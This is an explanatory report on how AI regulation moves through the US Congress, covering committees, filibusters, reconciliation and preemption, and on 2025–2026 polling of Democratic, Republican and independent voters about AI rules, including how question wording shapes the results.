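# Public opinion, constituent pressure and congressional positions on AI regulation in the United States

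## How AI rules reach a vote in Congress, and what a party position is

Congress, the president and the fifty states can all make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, and so far the states have made most of them. Pollsters find that majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters want more regulation, yet by December 2026 Congress had passed no broad AI safety law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of bills in the House and Senate to regulate the industry or help it grow. But in mid-September no safety bill seemed to have the support it needed, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

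A popular bill can die in Congress without anyone voting against it. Legislators may be partly ignoring the public, but a bill's failure alone doesn't show that, so this section explains the procedure first.

### The route of a bill

The House of Representatives has 435 members, who each represent a district and face election every two years. The Senate has 100 members, two from each state, who serve six-year terms. Both chambers must pass the same text of a bill before it goes to the president. Bills that haven't passed both chambers expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so AI bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

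A new bill normally goes to a committee, a panel of members who specialize in its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which ones get attention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the key step is the markup, a meeting at which committee members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber, and committees rarely hold one unless they expect the bill to succeed. A bill the chair dislikes usually stays in committee without action, and constituents (the people who live in the district or state a legislator represents) cannot look up who stopped it.

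In the House, the majority party's leaders then decide which bills reach the floor, so a bill that most members support is unlikely to pass if the Speaker opposes it. Leaders can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Or they can go through the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine seats to the minority's four. That committee sets the terms of debate for the bill, which can then pass by a simple majority.

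Senate leaders have weaker tools. The majority leader typically proposes which bill to take up, but senators can filibuster most questions by debating them for as long as they wish, or threatening to. To end a filibuster, at least 16 senators sign a motion for cloture. The Senate votes on the motion two session days later, and 60 senators must usually agree. At most 30 more hours of consideration follow, and then a final vote, which takes only a simple majority. Opponents can also filibuster the earlier question of whether to take the bill up, so its supporters may need 60 votes twice. The Senate often avoids these steps by unanimous consent, but a single senator can prevent that by objecting.

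The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill passed by Congress. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concludes that legislators typically have to accommodate the president's position much earlier in the process. A president who opposes AI regulation can therefore shape a bill without vetoing it.

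Elections change who holds some of these powers. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). They will then choose the committee chairs and set the floor schedule, but the 60-vote hurdle and the president's veto will remain.

### Two shortcuts

Budget reconciliation is a way around the filibuster. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to Budget "Reconciliation"*, it begins when the House and Senate agree on a budget resolution with directives for particular committees. Senate debate on the resulting bill is limited, so supporters don't need 60 votes to end debate and can pass the bill with a simple majority.

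The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can include. It is named after Senator Robert Byrd, who complained in 1985 that a single reconciliation bill contained 122 items that did not belong there. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) describes the rule's six definitions of "extraneous" matter. The two most likely to apply to an AI rule cover provisions that change neither federal spending nor revenue, and provisions whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to their policy effects.

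A provision can fail the second test even if it would save a lot of money. In 2015 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, reviewed a proposal to repeal the requirement that most Americans have health insurance. Together with repeal of a similar mandate on employers, it would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The parliamentarian still advised that it broke the rule, because its effect on policy far outweighed its effect on the budget. Cutting the tax penalty for being uninsured to zero was acceptable, though some people argued that this had the same effect as repeal.

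By that standard, a requirement to test AI models looks hopeless because it would move hardly any federal money. A drafter's best chance is to turn the requirement into a condition on federal spending. Sponsors tried this in 2025 by tying a moratorium on state AI laws to broadband money, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Byrd rule takes effect only if a senator objects, and 60 senators can vote to waive the objection. If the objection succeeds, only the offending text is removed and the rest of the bill goes on. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* counted 23 reconciliation measures since late 1985 and found action under the rule on 19.

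The other shortcut is to attach a text to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, usually the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Provisions on all sorts of subjects are added this way. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) reports that the version the House passed in December 2025 included language from a separate bill on survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the next one, for fiscal 2027, had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October 2026.

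A defense bill can still be filibustered or vetoed, but attaching an AI clause to one gives the clause a guaranteed place on Congress's agenda and means opponents would have to vote against the whole bill to stop it. When a conference committee settles the differences between the House and Senate versions, neither chamber can amend the result. The final vote is therefore almost useless as evidence of a senator's position on AI, because a senator who votes yes may support the AI clause, oppose it or never have read it.

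### Preemption, and why the states went first

Preemption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish express from implied preemption. Congress preempts expressly when it specifies in a statute which state laws the statute displaces. A court can also find preemption implied, for instance because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law interferes with what Congress intended. A federal AI law that never mentions the states could therefore still override some of their rules. Drafters who want to protect certain state laws add a savings clause that lists them.

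Congress can also choose how much state law to override. It can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or forbid states from exceeding the federal standard. It can also limit which subjects the override covers and how long it lasts. A 2026 House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would preempt only state rules aimed at developing AI models, and only for three years. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the bill would leave in place state laws that apply to everyone and those on how people use AI products.

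A moratorium on state AI laws is a federal ban, for a set number of years, on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. It doesn't have to put any federal rule in their place. The advocacy group Center for American Progress argues in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that this makes a moratorium worse than ordinary preemption. The word causes confusion because politicians also use it to mean nearly the opposite, a halt to AI development itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson used it that way in September 2026 when he rejected such a halt.

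Adkins and colleagues describe the general arguments on both sides of preemption. Supporters say it gives companies one set of national rules, which federal agencies have the expertise to write, while opponents say states can experiment and answer more directly to their citizens. On AI, the Center for American Progress grants that small companies may have some reason to worry about the cost of following fifty rulebooks. But it argues that the largest firms can afford to comply, and that industry helped create the patchwork of state laws by fighting federal privacy bills that would have replaced it. The disagreement seems to depend on what Congress would put in place of state rules. People who want strong rules can favor preemption if they trust Congress to pass a strong national standard, or oppose it if they expect a weak one or none.

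States acted first on AI mainly because Congress did not. State legislators had watched Congress debate online privacy for years without passing a law, and many decided not to wait again. In 2023 they introduced over 440% more AI bills than in 2022, according to Turner Lee's *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*. Passing a state law is also easier, because a bill has to get through one legislature and past one governor, and it can deal with a single problem. Minnesota and Texas restrict political deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) in the period before an election, and Utah extended its definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

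Federal pressure has since influenced what states regulate. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws but exempted child safety measures. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* finds that states are turning to rules for companion chatbots, programs that act as a friend or partner, as the safer option.

### Five kinds of rule

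"AI regulation" covers proposals that have little in common, and a person can easily want one and oppose another. Most of those under debate fall into five kinds:

- Testing or review before release. Someone other than the developer examines a powerful model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it. Proposals differ on whether the examiner could block the release or only report. A Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a program to test advanced AI, including for loss of human control.
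- Transparency and incident reporting. Developers publish how they assess and manage severe risks, or tell the government when something goes wrong. The Obernolte–Trahan bill asks for public frameworks of this sort from large developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time.
- Rules on particular harms, such as deepfakes or chatbots for children. These restrict a use or a product, whatever the power of the model underneath.
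- Emergency shutdown powers. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a House bill under which developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to.
- Limits or pauses on advanced development. The government forbids building systems above some level of capability, for a time or until developers meet a condition.

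Preemption settles which government may write the rules, so it does not belong on the list. Congress can combine it with any of the five or with none. The Obernolte–Trahan bill combines transparency with preemption, and some AI safety advocates dislike the bill because of the preemption. A legislator who opposes it may well favor regulating AI.

### Three things people call a party's position

When newspapers write that "Republicans" or "Democrats" want something from AI policy, they may mean the party's voters, its members of Congress, or its leaders (the president, the Speaker and the heads of the party in each chamber). Polls record voters' opinions, while members of Congress show their positions through votes, sponsored bills and public statements. The term "party position" is best kept for elected officials, since voters' opinions can differ sharply from the position of the party they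 vote for.

Officials in the same party do not always agree either. In one week of September 2026, Roll Call found Republicans taking several different positions. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax." Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator, disputed the word "hoax" and wanted industry to write standards, some of which Congress could then put into law. Hawley wanted a formal federal testing program. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was drafting a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Among Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing, while some others objected to the preemption in her bill.

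Congressional procedure gives some of these people far more weight than others, which a simple count of positions would miss. Hawley has one vote in a hundred, while Thune, as majority leader, largely decides what the Senate takes up, and the president can veto bills that Congress passes. Leaders' policy is also the easiest to document. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and signed the executive order the next month, and the Justice Department set up a task force in January to sue over state AI laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In a later framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*.

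The president's policy does not bind every official in the party. The Next Web (2026) reported that the White House opposed a Republican state legislator's bill on frontier developers. The legislator thought it especially important to defend states' rights while a fellow Republican was in power, to show that the principle was not partisan.

### From an opinion to a vote

A voter may tell a pollster that the government should test powerful AI models before release, but many things have to happen before that answer can help produce a law.

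For public opinion on AI to influence a vote in Congress, it has to be stable enough to survive a differently worded question or a week's reflection. It also needs salience, which is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues. A legislator has little to fear from someone who favors testing but votes on grocery prices. Constituents then have to express their opinion through calls, emails, letters, visits or questions at town halls, which most people who hold an opinion never do. The legislator has to perceive what constituents want, often through staff summaries of their messages, and the people who write in may not resemble those who stay silent. A legislator who perceives it correctly may still take another position, out of conviction or loyalty to the party's leaders. One who sides with the voters may never get to vote on the issue because a committee chair did not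 schedule a markup.

Any of these can be present without the others, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the rest. A poll showing 80% support measures opinion but provides almost no information about salience. A large number of phone calls shows that people are contacting the legislator, who may still discount the calls as the work of an organized campaign.

Agreement between voters and a legislator does not prove that the voters influenced the legislator. Responsiveness means that legislators change what they do because public opinion changed, or because they learned something new about it. A senator who has favored AI testing for years, in a state where most people also favor it, may not be responding to voters at all. Voters may also adopt a position because of a party cue, a signal from their party's leaders about what to think. The resulting agreement can look like responsiveness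 even though the leaders influenced the voters.

Legislators read polls, so public opinion can reach them even if no constituent calls. Voters can also replace a legislator instead of persuading one, but only if enough of them care about AI, or if the candidate they prefer for other reasons happens to agree with them about it.

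## What Republican, Democratic and independent voters say about AI rules

In 2026, four pollsters asked Americans whether the government should regulate AI, or do more to regulate it. All four found majorities in favor among both Democrats and Republicans, but the gap between the parties varied a good deal. Support was 24 percentage points higher among Democrats in one poll and 5 points higher among Republicans in another taken during the same weeks.

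In this section, "Democrats" and "Republicans" mean members of the public, not officials. Some pollsters surveyed all adults, and others surveyed only registered or likely voters.

### Demand for more regulation

The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans comes from a survey for the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no obvious stake in the answer. SSRS surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, mostly online, between February 17 and March 20, 2026. It asked whether the government had done "too little," "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% answered "too little," including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

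That Republican majority is thin. Just over 500 Republicans took part, which gives a margin of error of five to six points after weighting, so the true figure could be slightly below half.

SSRS repeated the question between June 16 and July 19 with 1,320 people, nearly all of whom had also answered in the spring. In the repeat survey, 68% said "too little," including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* treats the overall figure as unchanged because a rise of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

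In the summer, 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats thought the government had done about the right amount in regulating AI. Few in either party thought it had done too much (9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats), so the two groups disagree about whether there is already enough regulation.

Vanderbilt University's Unity Poll of 1,032 adults, conducted from February 20 to 23, found the opposite pattern, with 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in favor of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. If each party supplied around 400 respondents, a difference of up to seven points could arise by chance, so the result is safer to read as showing no clear gap between the parties. That is still very different from what Annenberg found.

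Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) falls in between, with 66% of respondents in early October wanting more regulation and 12% wanting less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messages, so it has an interest in finding popular causes for Democratic politicians. That makes its finding of majority Republican support a little more persuasive, because a position popular with both parties' voters gives Democrats less of an advantage over Republicans.

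Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending October 5. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. The Republican figure matches Navigator's, while the Democratic figure is six points higher. Among all registered voters, 57% said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. A third of Republicans agreed with this criticism of the administration. Most Republican voters in this poll therefore want stricter regulation, which the Republican president has resisted, but most do not fault his administration for neglecting the risks.

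Bipartisan support for AI regulation predates 2026. In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether the government should strictly regulate AI, and 58% of Americans agreed. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were in favor. They describe the parties as "of one mind," partly because party made no significant difference once they accounted for race, education, income, ideology and other traits. That description seems too strong given the 12-point gap. Ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so accounting for ideology removes much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

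Independents' views are harder to measure because Annenberg counts people who lean toward a party with that party, which leaves few independents in its sample. Its original spring tables, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), included only 115, of whom 72% said "too little." The center later sorted the same respondents differently. Its August tables, published under the same title, list 162 independents for the spring, of whom 61% said "too little," the same share as in the summer. The apparent 11-point drop in independents' support between the center's two press releases comes entirely from the new sorting.

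Even a sample of 162 people has a margin of error of around ten points, too large for a precise estimate. Still, independents' views do not always fall between those of the two parties. In Navigator's October poll, 56% of independents wanted more regulation, a smaller share than in either party.

### Support for particular rules

Poll questions about specific rules help someone drafting a bill more than questions about regulation in general. Many of the published results come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a Washington advocacy group that wants stronger federal safety rules and benefits from polls showing that voters agree. AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026.

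In a survey reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68% of respondents supported having the government create a "formal review process" for the most advanced AI models before their wide release. Support was 76% among Democrats, 64% among Republicans and 63% among independents. The survey came about a week after President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for government review.

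Democrats and Republicans were closer on other questions in the same survey. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release. The two results suggest that Republicans like testing itself more than government review. Democrats were slightly more favorable when the government ran the process. But the two questions may have differed in other ways, and each party's figure is uncertain by several points.

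Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found a similar preference for outsiders in a 2025 Gallup survey. Asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% of adults named independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company that built the system. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. The survey company Verasight polled 1,690 adults and found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

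The same survey, which offers the best evidence on transparency, found that 89% would require companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. A 43% plurality thought rules drafted by the AI industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

Shutdown powers are also popular, though pollsters have tested their parts separately. AIPI found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed "off" switch. Verasight found 80% support for letting the federal government block a risky system. Neither question fully covers the House bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Some voters might support an off switch but not want a cabinet secretary to control it.

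Several pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety and faster development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Keeping the rules had the support of 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in AI and other technologies. The result is more credible because a sponsor worried about losing a technological race had little reason to want it. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

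In a Fox News poll of voters from May 15 to 18, 2026, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of innovation. *Trump and AI*, a set of poll results with no named sponsor, covers 1,007 likely voters surveyed on September 15 and 16. Among them, 80% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation.

Legislators care most about their own voters, but most national polls are too small to break down by state or district. To help fill that gap, AIPI polled places with close races in April 2026. AIPI's *New Polling* reports 81% support for regulatory guardrails both in toss-up House districts and in states with competitive Senate races. Opposition to any regulation was 8% in the districts and 6% in the states. The 81% is probably at the upper end of the support a real bill would get, because "guardrails"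 sounds appealing and no cost was stated.

### Slowing or stopping development

Support for slowing AI development varies more with the question asked than support for testing does. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64% thought so, and that the concern crossed party lines (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

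According to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), half of the 1,502 registered voters in a September survey thought AI was moving too fast. This was the lowest share in the three surveys, even though the sponsor had good reason to want a high one. The sponsor was a new organization founded by Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him a leading target.

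International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that more than half of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be good. Support was much higher in a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults conducted from September 24 to 27. Nearly eight in ten favored slowing or stopping development to better understand the safety risks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac combined slowing and stopping in one question and included a reason for doing so, so drafters cannot use its figure to determine how many people would accept a complete stop.

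In AIPI's June survey, which came closest to testing support for a conditional ban, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build systems until they can control them. The wording makes agreement easy, since almost no one would argue that companies should build systems they cannot control. A statute would have to name the systems it covers, specify who judges whether they are controllable and set penalties for building them anyway, and each of those details could reduce support. For now, the polls are much better evidence of unease about the pace of AI than of support for any particular pause.

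### The results side by side

In the table below, "D+12" means that support was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and "R+5" means that it was 5 points higher among Republicans. A dash means that the published account of the poll does not include the figure. The latest results are from October 2026, before the midterm elections.

| Gap | What respondents supported | Poll | Sample | Dem. % | Ind. % | Rep. % |
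|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R+5 | Regulating AI | Vanderbilt, Feb. 2026 | 1,032 adults | 56 | – | 61 |
| 0 | Mandatory safety tests before release | AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 72 | – | 72 |
| D+1 | Not building systems until they are controllable | AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 84 | – | 83 |
| D+5 | A guaranteed off switch | AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 88 | – | 83 |
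| D+6 | Protecting the public ahead of innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | Voters | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| D+7 | Safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, Sept. 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 80 | 77 | 73 |
| D+9 | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | Adults | 88 | 79 | 79 |
| D+12 | Government review before release | AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 76 | 63 | 64 |
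| D+12 | Strict regulation of AI | UMass Amherst, Apr. 2025 | Adults | 66 | – | 54 |
| D+13 | More regulation of AI | Navigator, Oct. 2026 | Adults or voters nationwide | 74 | 56 | 61 |
| D+19 | Stricter regulation of AI | Reuters/Ipsos, Oct. 2026 | Registered voters | 80 | – | 61 |
| D+22 | "Too little" regulation so far | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | 80 | 61 | 58 |
| D+24 | "Too little" regulation so far | Annenberg, Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 1,330 adults | 77 | 61 | 53 |
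| D+26 | Limits on building data centers | Reuters/Ipsos, Oct. 2026 | Registered voters | 69 | 55 | 43 |

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans support every item except the last. Democrats are usually more favorable, by margins ranging from one point to more than twenty.

Sponsorship by advocacy groups cannot fully explain the small partisan gaps, although three of the smallest come from AIPI. AIPI found gaps of 0 and 12 points within a single survey, and Vanderbilt, which is not an advocacy group, found no clear gap. Question wording, who answers and chance can all affect the result. In a March 2026 survey by Napolitan News Service (2026), Republicans were slightly more worried about too little regulation than about helping China (48% to 42%).

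Data centers, which house the computers that run AI, are the exception to the agreement. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), reports that 56% of registered voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll supported limits on building them, but only 43% of Republicans did. Yet in Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of Republicans opposed a new data center in their own area. Some Republicans apparently oppose both having a data center nearby and having the government restrict them. Voters could similarly dislike what a company is doing on AI safety but still oppose a law against it.

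Republicans and Democrats also disagree about international cooperation. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A bill that relied on an international agreement could therefore lose support from some Republicans who favor domestic AI testing.

### What has changed since 2023

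The two longest polling series, from Pew and Gallup, measure how people feel about AI, not whether they want it regulated. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who are more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then held nearly steady at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The rise came around the time ChatGPT became widely known.

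Overall concern about AI held steady because opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats nearly canceled out. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. Until then, Republicans had been the more worried group in every year since Pew began asking in 2021.

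Concern about AI also shifted between generations and is no longer more common among older adults. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show a temporary improvement in opinion of AI that Pew's do not. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. On both Gallup's and Pew's measures, the public is about as negative in 2026 as it was in 2023. The claim that Americans have recently turned against AI is true of young adults, and of the public over the past year on Gallup's measure, but not of the public over the whole period.

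In September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In the same poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Evidence on demand for regulation itself covers less than a year. Navigator first measured it in December 2025, in a poll of 1,000 registered voters. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) described support in that poll as similar across the parties. The share wanting more regulation had risen by six points by October 2026. Two polls of 1,000 people can differ by four or five points by chance, so the increase was probably real, though perhaps small.

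Annenberg found no clear change in opinion on regulation between spring and summer, which does not contradict Navigator's results. Annenberg's second survey ended in July, and by Navigator's October poll the leaders of some frontier AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown. Opinion on regulation may therefore have moved mainly in the autumn. Annenberg's questions could detect a large shift, since they showed opposition to local data centers rising 12 points over the same few months.

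### Trust in the government to regulate

Pew reported in 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI but that their "views on regulation differ." The difference was in whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, not in whether they wanted more regulation, which Pew had not asked. In a separate survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to do so, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than their own country.

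Many Democrats evidently want strict AI rules but doubt that the current government would write good ones. In February 2026, 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In an Annenberg poll conducted in the same weeks, 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little.

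Much of this distrust depends on who holds the presidency. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government on AI. Two years later, under President Trump, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Partisans usually shift this way on questions about trusting the government. Policy had also changed, so some people may have been reacting to what each administration did.

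Even so, most Republicans lacked confidence with a Republican in the White House. The public seems to want AI regulation but to expect the government to do it badly, which may be why independent experts do so well in these surveys. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and industry. A new federal agency got 33%. AI companies and an international organization got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list.

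In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. Republicans, whose party has traditionally defended states' rights, were no more in favor of state leadership than Democrats. But people who want the federal government to lead may not want Congress to override state laws before it has decided on its own rules.

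### Age, sex and AI use

Other divisions among voters can be as large as the partisan one, but mostly in how people feel about AI. In Navigator's October poll, 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 21% were more hopeful than anxious, while men were split almost evenly, 34% to 35%. College-educated women were especially anxious, at 51% to 19%.

Young adults have become the most pessimistic age group about AI's effect on society. Pew found in February 2026 that 48% of those under 30 expected the effect over the next 20 years to be negative, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Age differences are smaller on regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of adults under 30 thought the government had done too little, compared with 70% of those 65 and older and 64% of those aged 30 to 49, the least likely group to think so. Vanderbilt found almost no difference between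 the youngest and oldest groups.

People who use AI a lot are much more optimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. The difference remained after Annenberg accounted for party, age, education and other traits.

Heavy users of AI are only slightly less likely than non-users to want more rules. In the same survey, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they loved the technology. Wider use of AI may well improve its reputation without much reducing the demand for rules.

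## How question wording and sampling change the measured agreement

Question wording and sampling both affect how much Democrats and Republicans seem to agree about AI. They probably explain part of the difference between the 24-point partisan gap that Annenberg found in early 2026 and the slight Republican lead that Vanderbilt found in the same weeks. Several common wording faults raise support in both parties, which makes agreement look broader than it is.

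### Habitual agreement and improvised answers

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster gives them, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Suppose a fifth of each party's voters agree with everything, and that among the rest, 60% of Democrats but only 40% of Republicans favor some AI rule. If the pollster presents the rule as a statement to agree or disagree with, 68% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans will agree. The rule appears to have majority support in both parties, although most Republicans with a real opinion oppose it.

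The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, used this agree-disagree format in December 2025. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,800 registered voters agreed that AI would "eliminate or reduce job opportunities," and 20% disagreed. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given, which they could not have done if the question had been whether AI would increase or reduce job opportunities.

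A YouGov poll (2026) gives a rough upper limit on the share of people who agree with any statement they are shown. In late May, it showed Americans five statements about AI without naming who had made them. Of those polled, 83% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI cannot know what love or work mean, and 65% agreed with Google's chief executive that AI will open up possibilities we can't yet imagine. Only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence. People who agree with everything therefore made up at most 22% of the sample, and probably much less.

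Other respondents have no settled view and make up an answer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that wants limits on advanced AI, just under half of adults could correctly judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could judge whether it can act to avoid being shut down. Half still thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Some of them must have been guessing about the technology, though people can reasonably want safeguards on something they don't understand.

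Improvised answers can inflate or hide agreement. If people guess evenly between two options, they pull both parties' results toward 50%, which hides a real consensus as easily as a real disagreement. Guessing is a bigger problem when the wording suggests which answer is respectable, because people without a view are likely to choose that answer.

### One-sided descriptions and missing "don't know" options

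In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group campaigning against the moratorium, then polled 1,022 voters with the company Echelon Insights. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 81% of voters, including 78% of Republicans, agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade."

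That wording makes it awkward to disagree. "Force" and "sit on the sidelines" describe the moratorium in its opponents' terms, and the statement leaves out its supporters' main argument, that companies need one national standard. It also combines several claims, so someone who only thinks AI is exciting and risky may agree with all of it.

In the same survey, 59% of voters opposed putting the provision in the budget bill when asked about it directly. Among Republicans, 50% were opposed and 31% in favor, so opposition was 28 points lower than agreement with the loaded statement. A third version included a warning that a ban on state laws could roll back protections for children. Its results fell in between, with 70% of voters and 68% of Republicans saying Congress should not prohibit such laws.

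A plainer question a few weeks later gave nearly the same result as the direct one. The Institute for Family Studies, which also criticized the moratorium, worked with YouGov to ask 763 people who had voted in 2024 about legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years." *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points, close to the 19-point margin among Republicans in the Echelon survey. Many voters in both parties opposed the moratorium, but the share of Republicans who did was closer to half than to four-fifths.

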